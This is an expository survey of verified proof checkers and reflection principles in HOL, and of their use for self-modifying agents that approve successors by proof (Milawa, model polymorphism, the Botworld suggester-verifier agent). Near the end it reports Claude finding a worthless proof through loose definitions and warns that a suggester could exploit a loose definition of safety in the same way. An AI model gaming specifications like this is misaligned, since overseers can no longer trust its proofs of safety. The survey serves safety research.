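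In 2022, Abrahamsson reported that the proofs about Candle were complete, but that Candle could not yet fully replace HOL Light because the team hadn't finished adapting the libraries. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) is an extended account of the system.

### Overloaded constants in Isabelle

None of these proofs apply directly to Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used HOL system. Isabelle lets users overload a constant by giving it different definitions at different types, so 0 can be a number at one type and a matrix of zeros at another.

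Overloading undermines the soundness argument for definitions. That argument relies on existing constants keeping their meanings, but an overloaded definition can change the meaning of a constant introduced earlier. It can also hide a circular definition. Suppose a constant c exists at every type but has no definition yet. A user defines a type T whose elements are the truth values True and c, and then defines c at type `bool` as "T has more than one element". If c is true, T contains only True, so c is false. If c is false, T contains both True and False, so c is true.

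Neither definition mentions itself, but c depends on T and T depends on c. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle used to accept definitions like these, because its test for circularity followed dependencies through constants but not through types.

They proposed two conditions for safe overloading. First, no two definitions of a constant may apply to the same type. For example, a definition for lists of any type would conflict with one for lists of numbers. Second, tracing what a definition depends on, through both constants and types, must always come to an end. They proved on paper that a system enforcing both conditions is consistent.

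Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, produced the first machine-checked version of this proof. They found and fixed two mistakes in the original, both about variable names and substitution. They reused Candle's description of the syntax but had to rebuild almost all of the semantics. For full HOL, their result still assumes a universe with an infinite set.

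The system also has to protect the constants that appear in HOL's axioms from overloading. Users can't overload equality or the choice operator, and the system can mark other constants as fixed, such as the "for all" and "there exists" used to state the axiom of infinity. Overloading either of these would change the axiom's meaning at some types, and the consistency proof would no longer apply.

In 2020 they had no verified program for this logic, because they hadn't yet verified the algorithm that tests for circular definitions. In 2022 Abrahamsson reported that work on a verified test was complete, and saw no reason why Candle couldn't eventually use the extended kernel. For Isabelle itself, Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf have verified a program that rechecks its proofs. The program still relies on an unverified translation from Isabelle's internal proofs and on the unverified ML compiler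 that Isabelle uses.

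## Getting from provable to true by assuming more

Kumar and colleagues proved in HOL4 that inner HOL is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true in every model. A reasoner usually wants to know whether a statement is true of the things it has defined itself. Suppose it has defined a property `Safe` of two numbers and learns that inner HOL proves "for all t, Safe t 0". In the tree for this statement, `Safe` is only a name, and different models can interpret it differently. The soundness theorem doesn't let the reasoner conclude that Safe t 0 holds for all t when `Safe` and the numbers are its own.

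The toy language of sums had no such gap, because `holds` turned each tree directly into an outer statement. In HOL, types prevent this direct translation. The types of inner HOL are trees, and outer HOL doesn't let the type of a function's result depend on which tree the function receives. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) points out that a denotation function must therefore place the values of all terms in one big type, the universe of sets μ. Given the tree for 5, the denotation function returns an element of μ that represents 5.

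In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* closed the gap by building a model in which every name stands for a copy of the outer object with that name. The tree for a statement is true in this model exactly when the statement itself holds. Soundness applies to every model, including this one. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein thought working only on the theory might leave researchers with a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

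### Copying values into the universe of sets

An ML program called `term_to_deep` walks through an outer term and builds the matching tree. For `Suc x`, which means x + 1, it returns

`Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)`

Corner brackets are shorthand for the output of `term_to_deep`, so ⌜Suc x⌝ is this tree. HOL4 checks a proof about the meaning of each tree that `term_to_deep` builds, so nobody has to trust `term_to_deep` itself.

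Fallenstein and Kumar also define a function `to_inner` that sends each outer value to the element of μ that represents it. This function must be one-to-one. If it sent 0 and 1 to the same element, the inner equation 0 = 1 would be true in the model, and we could no longer infer facts about numbers from truth in the model. More exactly, μ must contain a set whose elements match the values of the outer type one for one. That set serves as the inner version of the type.

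It doesn't matter which element represents 5 as long as the copy is one-to-one, so Fallenstein and Kumar use HOL's choice operator to pick a copy. If a type has no such copy, the operator still returns a function, but the function is useless. Theorems about `to_inner` therefore assume that such a copy exists.

Each copied value also carries a label with its type, so that values of different types never share an element. Without labels, the copies of the numbers and the copies of the lists of numbers could form the same set. The choice operator picks some number from all the numbers and some list from all the lists, and the copies of these two picks could be different elements of that set. But in a model, what the operator does at a type depends only on the type's set, so it couldn't match both picks.

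Truth values and functions need separate treatment because HOL's semantics fixes how they are represented. A true statement becomes the element True, a false one becomes False, and a function becomes a set of pairs. For example, the copied `Suc` pairs the element representing each number n with the element representing n + 1.

### The certificate for Suc x

For almost any outer term, Fallenstein and Kumar's automation proves a certificate theorem, which equates the meaning of the term's tree with the copy of the term's value. The certificate for `Suc x` amounts to this:

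```
If
  1. μ obeys the set axioms, and the model is well formed
  2. to_inner is one-to-one on numbers
  3. "num" and "Suc" have the same arity and type inside as outside
  4. the model sends "num" to the set of copied numbers,
     and "Suc" to the copy of Suc
  5. the variable "x" has the value to_inner x
then
  meaning of ⌜Suc x⌝  =  to_inner (Suc x)
```

The automation proves it from the leaves of the tree upwards. By assumption 4, the leaf `Suc` means the copied function. By assumption 5, the leaf `x` means `to_inner x`. The whole tree therefore means the copied function applied to `to_inner x`. That function maps `to_inner x` back to a number, adds one and copies the sum. The number is x because `to_inner` is one-to-one, so the copy is `to_inner (Suc x)`.

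Larger terms work the same way. One general lemma combines the certificates of a function and its argument into a certificate for the application, and another does the same for terms that build functions. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the tool that translates HOL4 functions into CakeML produces its proofs by a very similar method.

### A model in which names keep their meanings

A certificate is useful only if some model satisfies its assumptions. `Suc` and `Safe` are both defined constants, so the model has to give the right meaning to definitions. HOL4 doesn't normally keep an explicit list of users' definitions, so the user has to supply one. The automation then replays the list in inner HOL and adjusts the model for each definition.

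The automation starts from a model of HOL's basic axioms, which exists if μ satisfies the set axioms and contains an infinite set. Kumar and colleagues had proved that such a model can always be extended to cover new definitions, but the extension may give a name the wrong meaning. For example, the constant c from earlier has only the axiom c > 3, and their proof interprets it as its witness, 5. But in outer HOL, c could be any number above 3. The automation therefore overrides the model so that c means `to_inner c`, whichever number c is in outer HOL.

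The altered model must still satisfy the axiom c > 3. It does, because outer HOL contains the same definition, so c > 3 is a theorem there. The automation proves a certificate for "c > 3" and uses it to transfer this fact from outer HOL to the model. The reflection principle will later use certificates in the other direction, from the model to outer HOL.

For defined types, the automation has to prove that a one-to-one copy exists. Since a defined type is part of an older one, a copy of the older type contains a copy of the new one. By tracing types back this way, the automation can prove that a copy exists for every type except `ind`, HOL's basic infinite type, and any type variables in the statement.

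MIRI reports that the most important difficulty the theory had not predicted came from polymorphism. A constant such as list reversal has a separate meaning for each type of list, and there are infinitely many of these types. The automation adjusts the model only at the finitely many types that the statement needs. The choice operator is also polymorphic, and it belongs to the starting model. Fallenstein and Kumar had to extend the older existence proof to show that a model can match any finite number of the operator's outer choices. Their work doesn't support axioms that users add.

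The automation takes about 1,800 lines of ML, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

### From an inner proof to an outer fact

`Safe` can be any property of two numbers. For example, Fallenstein and Kumar suggest letting `Safe t v` mean that v is not Suc t. The statement "for all t, Safe t 0" then means that 0 is not the successor of any number.

Suppose inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, Safe t 0⌝. By soundness, this tree's meaning in the adjusted model is True. By the certificate theorem, that meaning is the copy of the outer statement. The copy is True only if the outer statement holds, so Safe t 0 holds for all t.

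Two assumptions remain: μ obeys the set axioms, and `ind` has a one-to-one copy in μ. Fallenstein and Kumar replace both with assumptions about size. They take μ to be a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which has to meet three conditions:

- **Uncountable:** it is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- **Strong limit:** the power set of any smaller set is also smaller.
- **Regular:** a union of smaller sets is also smaller, provided that there are fewer of them than the cardinal itself.

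The natural numbers meet the last two conditions if "smaller" means "finite", because a finite set has finitely many subsets and the union of finitely many finite sets is finite. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that meets the same two conditions.

If μ has such a size, it has as many elements as it has subsets smaller than itself. Each element x can therefore stand for one of those subsets, and "a is a member of x" can mean that a belongs to the subset x stands for. The set axioms then follow. For example, power sets exist because μ is a strong limit, unions exist because it is regular, and an infinite set exists because it is uncountable. Every collection smaller than μ also counts as a set, so there is a copy of `ind` among the sets as long as `ind` is smaller than μ.

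With `ind ≺ μ` meaning that `ind` is smaller than μ, the finished theorem is:

```
⊢ strongly_inaccessible μ ∧ ind ≺ μ ⇒
    (inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 0)
```

Here "inner HOL proves" means that a derivation exists from HOL's axioms and the replayed definitions. The automation can prove a theorem like this for any statement that doesn't mention μ, but each type variable in the statement adds an assumption that it, too, is smaller than μ.

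The statement can even be false. In the example, "for all t, Safe t 1" is false because 1 is Suc 0, so the theorem for this statement implies that inner HOL has no proof of it. This instance alone implies that inner HOL is consistent, which is why the principle needs an extra assumption.

### One theorem for every numeral

A reasoner that wanted to use the principle for Safe t 0, Safe t 1, Safe t 2 and so on would have to run the automation again for each number. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid this with a uniform reflection principle:

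```
⊢ strongly_inaccessible μ ∧ ind ≺ μ ⇒
    ∀v. (inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. Safe t v⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t v)
```

The variable v belongs to outer HOL, and inside the brackets it stands for the numeral of its value. If v is 1, the inner statement is ⌜∀t. Safe t (Suc 0)⌝, and inner HOL has to prove only that statement, not one about all v.

The function `quote` supplies the numerals by turning a number into a tree, so `quote 2` is ⌜Suc (Suc 0)⌝. Unlike quotation in general, `quote` can be a function inside the logic, because it works on values. Since 1 + 1 and 2 are the same number, it returns the same numeral for both. Fallenstein and Kumar prove once that the numeral for v always means `to_inner v` in the model, and the uniform principle follows from this.

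If each v is the code number of a program, this single theorem covers every program the reasoner might consider, including ones nobody has written yet.

### What an inaccessible cardinal commits one to

Set theorists picture the universe of sets as a series of levels. The first level is empty, and each later one contains all the subsets of the level before. After infinitely many steps, they collect everything so far into a new level and continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes a sequence of axioms asserting that higher and higher levels exist. The first infinite level, V_ω, satisfies all the standard axioms ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) except the axiom of infinity, which amounts to the claim that V_ω exists. Adding infinity but leaving out the axiom of replacement gives Zermelo's set theory with choice, which is true in the level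 V_{ω+ω}. Replacement implies that this level exists too, and adding it gives full ZFC.

The next stronger assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal κ exists. All of ZFC is true in the level V_κ, so anyone who accepts that κ exists must also accept that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that such a cardinal exists.

HOL is near the bottom of this ladder. Benzmüller and Kirchner cite results showing that HOL with infinity and choice is exactly as strong as a subsystem of Zermelo's theory. Someone who trusts HOL and wants the reflection principle in this form therefore has to accept Zermelo's set theory, then ZFC, then one more axiom.

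For a set theorist this is a moderate assumption. Inaccessible cardinals come first in a long list of large cardinals, and they belong to the group that set theorists call small. Small large cardinals, unlike the measurable cardinals much further up the list, can exist in Gödel's constructible universe, which contains only sets definable from earlier ones. Inaccessible cardinals also turn up in questions that don't mention them. For example, ZFC plus the claim that every set in a certain natural class of sets of real numbers has a well-defined length is exactly as strong as ZFC plus one inaccessible cardinal. Lean's users are already used to a stronger assumption, since Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean assumes infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

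The added assumption is still unproved, and no proof checker can help justify it. Traditionally, mathematicians accept axioms because they are self-evident or because they define the subject, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both claims get harder to defend as the axioms get stronger.

In HOL4, the assumption is a condition in the theorem, with μ as a type variable, so it can't make HOL4 inconsistent. If no type were large enough, the theorem would still be true but would never apply. A reasoner that wants to act on the conclusion must remove the condition, which requires a type of inaccessible size. Benzmüller and Kirchner explain why ordinary definitions never provide one. Users build every HOL type from `ind` in finitely many steps, and if `ind` is countable, all these types are smaller than V_{ω+ω}. So the reasoner would have to declare a new type and add an axiom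 about its size. If that axiom were contradictory, the reasoner could prove that any successor was safe.

Fallenstein and Kumar say that an inaccessible cardinal is more than a model of HOL needs. They chose it partly to check their set axioms against a textbook definition. Someone who finds it too strong an assumption can use the version of the principle from just before they introduce the cardinal, which assumes only the set axioms and a copy of `ind`.

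Benzmüller and Kirchner proved full HOL consistent in Isabelle from much weaker assumptions. Their interface makes only seven assumptions about the universe. Roughly, the universe must have room for an infinite collection, pairs and power sets, but it doesn't need replacement or even unions. In their concrete model, the set for every HOL type lies in V_{ω+ω}, far below any inaccessible cardinal. Their version of HOL has no polymorphism, and they didn't prove a reflection principle for outer statements. But a one-step principle shouldn't need a much larger universe, since soundness and certificates supply the rest of the argument.

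### Where the principle stops

The automation can't copy μ into itself. Suppose some set x in μ contained a copy of every element of μ. By the set axioms, every subset of x is also an element of μ, so x would have at least as many elements as subsets. Cantor proved that this is impossible for any set. If a user runs the automation on a statement that mentions μ, it produces a theorem that assumes μ is smaller than itself, which is true but unusable because the assumption can never be met.

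This rules out, among other statements, "μ is strongly inaccessible", the assumption that justifies the principle. The inner proof can use only HOL's ordinary axioms and the replayed definitions, so the outer reasoner can assume something about sets that the inner one can't.

An obvious repair is to put the assumption into the statement itself. To get a conclusion ψ, the reasoner could ask for an inner proof of "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", but this mentions μ. It could use another type variable ν instead and ask for a proof of "if ν is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". The automation accepts this, and the resulting theorem is:

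```
⊢ strongly_inaccessible μ ∧ strongly_inaccessible ν ∧ ν ≺ μ ⇒
    (inner HOL proves ⌜strongly_inaccessible ν ⇒ ψ⌝ ⇒ ψ)
```

The theorem also needs `ind` to be smaller than μ. The inner proof may now assume one inaccessible cardinal, but the outer reasoner has to assume two. If the inner proof could assume two, the outer reasoner would need three. By Gödel's theorem, the outer reasoner must assume more than the inner proof, whatever statement is chosen. A reasoner that assumes one inaccessible cardinal can therefore use this method to trust a successor whose proofs assume none, but not a successor that makes the same assumption it does (see "Letting a reasoner approve its own replacement").

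## Letting a reasoner approve its own replacement

A reasoner needs no extra axioms to approve a successor that proves nothing new. It can require a proof that anything the successor accepts is already provable in the current system. The proof compares the two proof checkers without showing that their theorems are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa replaces its own checker ten times this way.

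Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the successor is allowed to reason as strongly as the present system and to approve its own successors. The known remedies cause something to diminish over successive replacements, and they differ mainly in what diminishes.

### Milawa's ten replacements

Milawa's logic is a simplified version of ACL2's, and its ordinary recursive functions are also Lisp programs. The original proof checker, `logic.proofp`, is one of these functions. It takes up the first 800 of the kernel's 1,700 lines and accepts only proofs that spell out every primitive step. The plan, according to Kookamara's *Milawa*, the project's web page, is to start with a checker A that people can verify by reading it, use A to verify a more powerful checker B, use B to verify C, and so on.

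The kernel's `switch` command carries out each replacement. As Davis and Myreen explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), the user must first prove a "fidelity claim" about the new checker. Leaving out some technical inputs, it reads:

```
for every x:
  if new-proofp accepts x,
  then there is a p such that logic.proofp accepts p
       and p has the same conclusion as x
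```

Milawa's primitive rules don't include one that turns "A or B" into "B or A", but two of them together produce the swap. One gives "not A or A" for any A. The other, called cut, combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C", which is "B or A" when C is A. The level 2 checker accepts the swap as one step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that takes a full proof of "A or B" and adds the missing steps, and proved that `logic.proofp` accepts the result. The level 2 checker never has to run this function. The fidelity claim uses it only to show that a full proof exists.

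Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind. Later levels add equality, case splitting and rewriting, and at level 11 a single step can carry out a whole series of tactics. Davis couldn't jump straight to level 11, because a proof of its fidelity claim in primitive steps would be far too large. Even the claim for level 2 needed 4,188 theorems, whose proofs fill 1.7 GB. Higher levels allow much shorter proofs, as one moderately hard theorem about Milawa's evaluator shows:

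| Level | Size of the proof (million Lisp pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed after using 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | under 3 minutes |

Suppose the new checker accepts a proof of φ. By the fidelity claim, φ has a primitive proof, so Milawa's logic proves □φ. The kernel then adds φ itself to its list of theorems, without a proof that □φ implies φ. This is safe only if the proofs that Milawa proves to exist really do exist, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that every formula has a proof. A kernel with a `switch` command that used this theory could install a checker that accepts everything.

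Proving that Milawa's logic is sound requires a stronger logic, and Davis and Myreen did this in HOL4. They also proved that the kernel follows the logic, even after any replacement that `switch` allows, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they built for Milawa, runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa compiles each new checker to machine code while Milawa is running, and the proof covers this compiler too. The final theorem applies to about 8,200 x86 instructions. Whatever input they receive, they either stop with an error message or print only formulas that are true under the semantics of Milawa's logic.

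A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this theorem, so Davis and Myreen also ran Milawa through all ten replacements, which took five days. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. The proof exposed two minor bugs in a kernel that many careful people had already read, though neither seems to have allowed a false theorem. The result still depends on trusting HOL4, the model of the processor, the operating system and the definitions in the theorem.

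The theorem covers checkers that nobody has written yet, as Vingean reflection requires. But Milawa's replacement checkers only allow shorter proofs and faster checking. If a new checker could prove even one formula that `logic.proofp` couldn't, its fidelity claim would be false. The `switch` command also stays the same throughout.

### A successor with the same powers

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the harder case with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. Under one safe policy, similar to Milawa's, the system requires a proof that the new version is safe until its next replacement, and checks that the new version has the same replacement mechanism, including the same proof checker. The designers then have to verify that mechanism only once.

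A more flexible policy would let new versions change the mechanism, as long as a proof covers everything the new version might later install. Suppose the system and the new version both reason in a theory T, and the new version will install something only if T proves it safe. To conclude that everything the new version installs will be safe, the current system must infer φ from "T proves φ" while reasoning in T, which Löb's theorem rules out.

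Fallenstein and Kumar suggest extending Milawa's idea to HOL, but the same obstacle limits their extension. Milawa requires a proof that a new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove. Their system would instead require a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements. It could therefore approve a checker that proves new theorems, but not one that uses all the assumptions behind the approval.

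### Levels of trust

Logicians avoid the obstacle by numbering their theories. Alan Turing in 1939 and Feferman in 1962 studied sequences that start with a theory T0, such as PA. T1 adds the reflection principle for T0, T2 adds the one for T1, and so on. T_ω combines all the finite stages, and the sequence continues from there. Turing and Feferman showed that, in a technical sense, such sequences prove every true sentence of arithmetic. The result has limited use because it depends on how one describes the infinite stages, and finding a description that yields a particular truth can be as hard as finding out whether it is true.

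Stuart Allen and colleagues built a similar scheme into the proof assistant Nuprl in 1990. They added a rule for inferring φ from "φ is provable" and assigned a level to each use of it. Using the rule at level 5 requires proving that φ has a proof that uses the rule only at levels 0 to 4. No level can be used to justify itself, so the rule avoids the contradiction.

A self-replacing system can move down such a sequence. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call this "descending trust":

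```
T100 proves:  if T99 proves φ, then φ
T99  proves:  if T98 proves φ, then φ
...
T1   proves:  if T0 proves φ, then φ
```

A system that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, which can approve one that reasons in T98. After a hundred replacements the system is down to T0 and can't approve another successor in this way. Each version also has weaker axioms than the one before, although it may be much better at finding proofs. A system that starts at T_ω can approve a first successor at any finite level, even a million, but that level then limits the number of further replacements.

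A cleverer construction, Marcello's Waterfall, allows an unlimited line of successors, but according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an account of a MIRI workshop, the construction runs into the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to achieve a goal at some point trusts its successor to do it, so it puts the job off. Each successor does the same, and the goal is never achieved. A modified waterfall avoids the paradox, but waterfall agents still have to modify themselves at every step to keep the trust of their earlier versions.

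### Model polymorphism

In descending trust, each system contains a number that decreases with each successor. Model polymorphism moves that number into the argument about the systems, so every version can use the same logic and the same rule for approving successors. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this in HOL4 with two predicates.

`Safe t v` means that system v and any versions it leads to behave safely through t replacements. `Safe 0 v` requires only that v behave safely until its next replacement. `Safe (t+1) v` requires `Safe 0 v` and also `Safe t w` for every successor w that v would install.

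`LCA` is a large-cardinal assumption that comes in degrees:

```
LCA 0 P      =  ind fits inside P
LCA (t+1) P  =  P is strongly inaccessible, and some
                smaller part Q of P satisfies LCA t Q
```

Here `ind` is HOL's basic infinite type. `LCA t μ`, or `LCA t` for short, means that μ is the last in an increasing sequence of t strongly inaccessible sizes. `LCA 0` requires no inaccessible sizes.

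The initial system, v0, installs a new version v only if it receives an inner HOL proof of this statement:

`for all t, LCA t → Safe t v`

Fallenstein and Kumar's automation proves a matching reflection principle in outer HOL, provided that `Safe` contains no type variables:

```
⊢ for every v:
    if inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, LCA t → Safe t v⌝,
    then for all t, LCA (t+1) → Safe t v
```

The outer conclusion assumes one more inaccessible size than the inner statement because Gödel's theorem requires a stronger outer assumption. To prove the principle for a given t, the automation uses `LCA (t+1)` to build a model of inner HOL in which `LCA t` is true. By soundness, `LCA t → Safe t v` is also true in this model, so `Safe t v` is too. The link between the model and outer HOL, described in the previous section, then gives `Safe t v` in outer HOL. The model may differ for each t, which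 is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

Suppose the designers have proved `Safe 0 v0`, that is, they have verified everything about v0 except its replacement mechanism. They now want to prove `LCA t → Safe t v0` for every t, and the case t = 0 is already done. For the case t + 1, they assume `LCA (t+1)` and consider any version v that v0 would install. Since v came with the required proof, the reflection principle gives `Safe t v`. This holds for every such v, so `Safe (t+1) v0` follows. Applying the principle uses up one inaccessible size, but v also needs to be safe through one fewer replacement than v0.

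The designers have now proved "for all t, LCA t → Safe t v0", which is the condition v0 requires a successor to meet. The same argument works inside inner HOL, so v0 can approve a copy of itself, or a better version that keeps the same rule. That version can approve its own successor in the same way.

### Two replacements, step by step

Suppose v0 installs v1, v1 installs v2, and v1 keeps v0's rule. The designers want `Safe 2 v0`, and they assume `LCA 2`, so there are two inaccessible sizes.

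1. **From v0 to v1.** v0 installs v1 only with an inner proof of "for all t, LCA t → Safe t v1". With t = 1, the reflection principle takes the designers from `LCA 2` to `Safe 1 v1`. This is true of any v1 that v0 would install, and they have already proved `Safe 0 v0`, so `Safe 2 v0` follows.
2. **From v1 to v2.** The inner proof about v1 has to show, among other things, that `LCA 1` implies `Safe 1 v1`. Its author checks v1's behaviour up to its next replacement, then uses the reflection principle inside inner HOL. With t = 0, the principle leads from `LCA 1` to `Safe 0 v2` for any v2 that v1 would install.
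3. **After v2.** The proof about v2 has to show that `LCA 0` implies `Safe 0 v2`. This requires no inaccessible sizes, only a check that v2 behaves safely until its next replacement.

The number of inaccessible sizes and the number of replacements still to come both go from 2 to 1 to 0. Neither number appears in the code of v0, v1 or v2. The proofs cover every t, so the same systems could go through a million replacements, and the designers would need `LCA 1000000` to show they stay safe.

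To cover any number of replacements, the designers have to assume `LCA t` for every t. This requires an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, is enough to provide a model. A Mahlo cardinal κ has κ inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, and researchers have used them to justify certain definitions in dependent type theory. Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean relies on similar large-cardinal assumptions.

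### What the agent still can't trust

Model polymorphism lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. In the workshop account's example, an agent facing a hard decision sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, so it could save time by taking the same action. But the copy's proof may assume as many inaccessible sizes as the agent does, and the reflection principle lets the agent trust a proof only if the agent assumes at least one more than the proof does.

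The agent can't fully trust its own past either. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem φ, writes it in a notebook and discards the proof. A week later it can infer from the note that it once proved φ, but it can't conclude φ. Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "φ is provable" as though it were φ, without ever asserting φ. This solves the notebook problem but doesn't help with copies or successors.

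Yudkowsky objected that even the trust in future versions is partly an artefact. An agent of this kind trusts its later self only because that self is later, so the passage of time makes the change that other agents have to make by rewriting themselves.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* avoids large cardinals by requiring less of a successor. An agent X accepts a successor Y if Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can accept a copy of itself, since the copy can't lose in fewer steps than X. Suppose X can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, Y can't lose in one step either. It follows that X can't lose in two steps, so neither can Y, and so on. The designers have to assume that PA is sound, but X doesn't have to prove it. Like Milawa, X establishes only that its successor is no worse than itself.

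### The attempt to build an agent in Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build a working agent based on model polymorphism, to see whether the details worked out and how hard they were. According to the Future of Life Institute's page for the project's $36,750 grant, the reason for the work was that existing software for formal reasoning had too little support for self-reference to make such agents easy to build.

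The setting was Botworld, a simulated world that Soares and Fallenstein had designed at MIRI. It is a grid of squares that can hold robots, each with a small computer inside. Robots can inspect, destroy, build and reprogram one another, so a robot's program is part of the world it acts on. The task was to write a robot that could change itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" might mean that a certain robot is never destroyed.

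The design has two parts. The suggester can be as complicated as its author likes, and nobody has to trust it. It proposes a command, together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof:

```
agent(obs, default):
    (command, proof) = suggester(obs, default)
    if verify(obs, default, command, proof)
        then command
        else default
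```

The command could be to install a new suggester, or to replace the whole agent.

By January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld in HOL4 and designed the agent, but had only partly proved the agent correct. Candle and the model polymorphism library were still unfinished. Kumar and Fallenstein reported two main difficulties.

The agent has to run a suggester that may change while the agent is operating. The natural way to do this is with an `eval` command, which takes a program as data and runs it. CakeML had no verified version of `eval` at the time, so the suggester's code was pasted into the agent's.

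The other difficulty was scale. The suggester's proofs take place in inner HOL, which therefore needs its own copy of Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery of model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection library has to replay all these definitions, and the time this takes grows faster than the number of definitions. They had started on another version that assumes definitions as axioms where possible, which saves time but gives users more to trust.

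Kumar concluded that the agent looked possible but would take more work than expected. The estimate was 4 person-years on top of the more than 25 that had gone into CakeML and the other prerequisites.

### How far the 2017 estimate still holds

Candle has removed most of the first difficulty. Its end-to-end theorem, complete by 2022, covers a system that compiles new code to machine code and runs it, so an agent no longer needs its suggester included in advance.

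Much of the remaining work now takes less effort because of AI. For example, Claude wrote all of Coquand's 50,000-line Agda proof of Gödel's second theorem. Kumar's estimate of 4 person-years is now much too high if most of that time would have gone into writing proofs.

Proofs that take less effort to produce don't make the reflection library run faster, however. The developer emberian met this problem in *svenvs*, a recent attempt at a similar system. emberian describes it as a code repository in which an AI agent may change its own policies, and even its proof checker, if Candle accepts a proof that the change is safe. By emberian's account, the proofs cover swapping Candle's kernel for another sound one, but no such swap has taken place on a running system. Approving a logically stronger kernel still depends on an unproved assumption. emberian expects the assumption to follow from Fallenstein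 and Kumar's `LCA` predicate, but the calculation needs too much processor time and memory.

The wording of the claim also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. While working toward Coquand's theorem, Claude found a short, worthless proof because the definitions allowed one. A suggester that searches for proofs of safety could exploit a loose definition of `Safe` in the same way.

### Amin's gated interpreters

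Amin applies approval by proof to a tower of interpreters, the kind of system that made procedural reflection so hard to reason about. Level 1 runs the user's program, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. A gate between neighbouring levels lets a program change the interpreter above it only if the change comes with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, so programs that already worked keep their results.

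The gate admits the earlier example from Black, in which numbers act as multipliers. Numbers couldn't act as functions before, so the change gives a result to expressions that had none, and `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. The gate blocks a change that would double every numerical result. `(+ 1 2)` would become 6, so no proof of conservative extension exists, and Lean's kernel rejects the change before it reaches the running system.

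Unlike Milawa's `switch`, Amin's gate can change. The level above each gate stores its policy, and a program can modify that policy only through the next gate up. This resembles Nuprl's numbered levels. Since every admitted change must be a conservative extension, the tower avoids conflict with Löb's theorem in the same way Milawa does. Amin lists the proof theory of iterated reflection as an open question.

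A person, a search program or a language model can propose the changes, and users need to trust only the gate. But conservative extension is a limited guarantee. For example, a program that mistakenly applied a number to arguments used to fail, but after the extension it continues with the wrong answer.

### Agents that don't reason by proof

Fallenstein and Soares accept an obvious objection to this line of work, that real agents don't decide what to do by proving theorems. But in the abstract that MIRI published, they point to a flaw in the usual alternative, expected utility maximisation, which requires an agent to work out what its successor would do. The agent can't do this if the successor is smarter.

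Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulties either. According to the workshop account, Paul Christiano's system for assigning probabilities to statements about its own probabilities is subject to a version of the procrastination paradox.

Kumar responded to the objection by asking for better designs. In their talk, Kumar and Fallenstein called for a successor to the suggester-verifier design that could also use reasoning without proofs, such as logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They also proposed reducing the safety of a whole system to the correctness of a small part. For seL4, a small operating system kernel, an argument about the system's architecture does this for security, and engineers can then verify the part that matters.

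This answer works well for the suggester. A language model can reason in any way as long as it produces a proof, and language models are now good at that. The verifier is harder to adapt, because it can check only a claim that somebody has stated exactly. In Botworld, the claim might be that a certain robot survives. Kumar and Fallenstein thought in 2017 that proofs about AI systems in general were premature, because it was still unclear what to prove.

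## Judging whether a self-verification claim holds

Even when the claim that a proof checker has "verified itself" is stated exactly and proved, we need to know what the theorem means, which axioms it uses, which program checked the proof, whether the proof relies on compiled code, and what it leaves out. Lean's manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks that answer some of these questions, and Rocq has counterparts for most of the checks.

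### Reading the statement

An audit starts with the statement, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement passes every later check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) contains a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a subtraction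 like this, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in Lean's online checking service accepted the proof.

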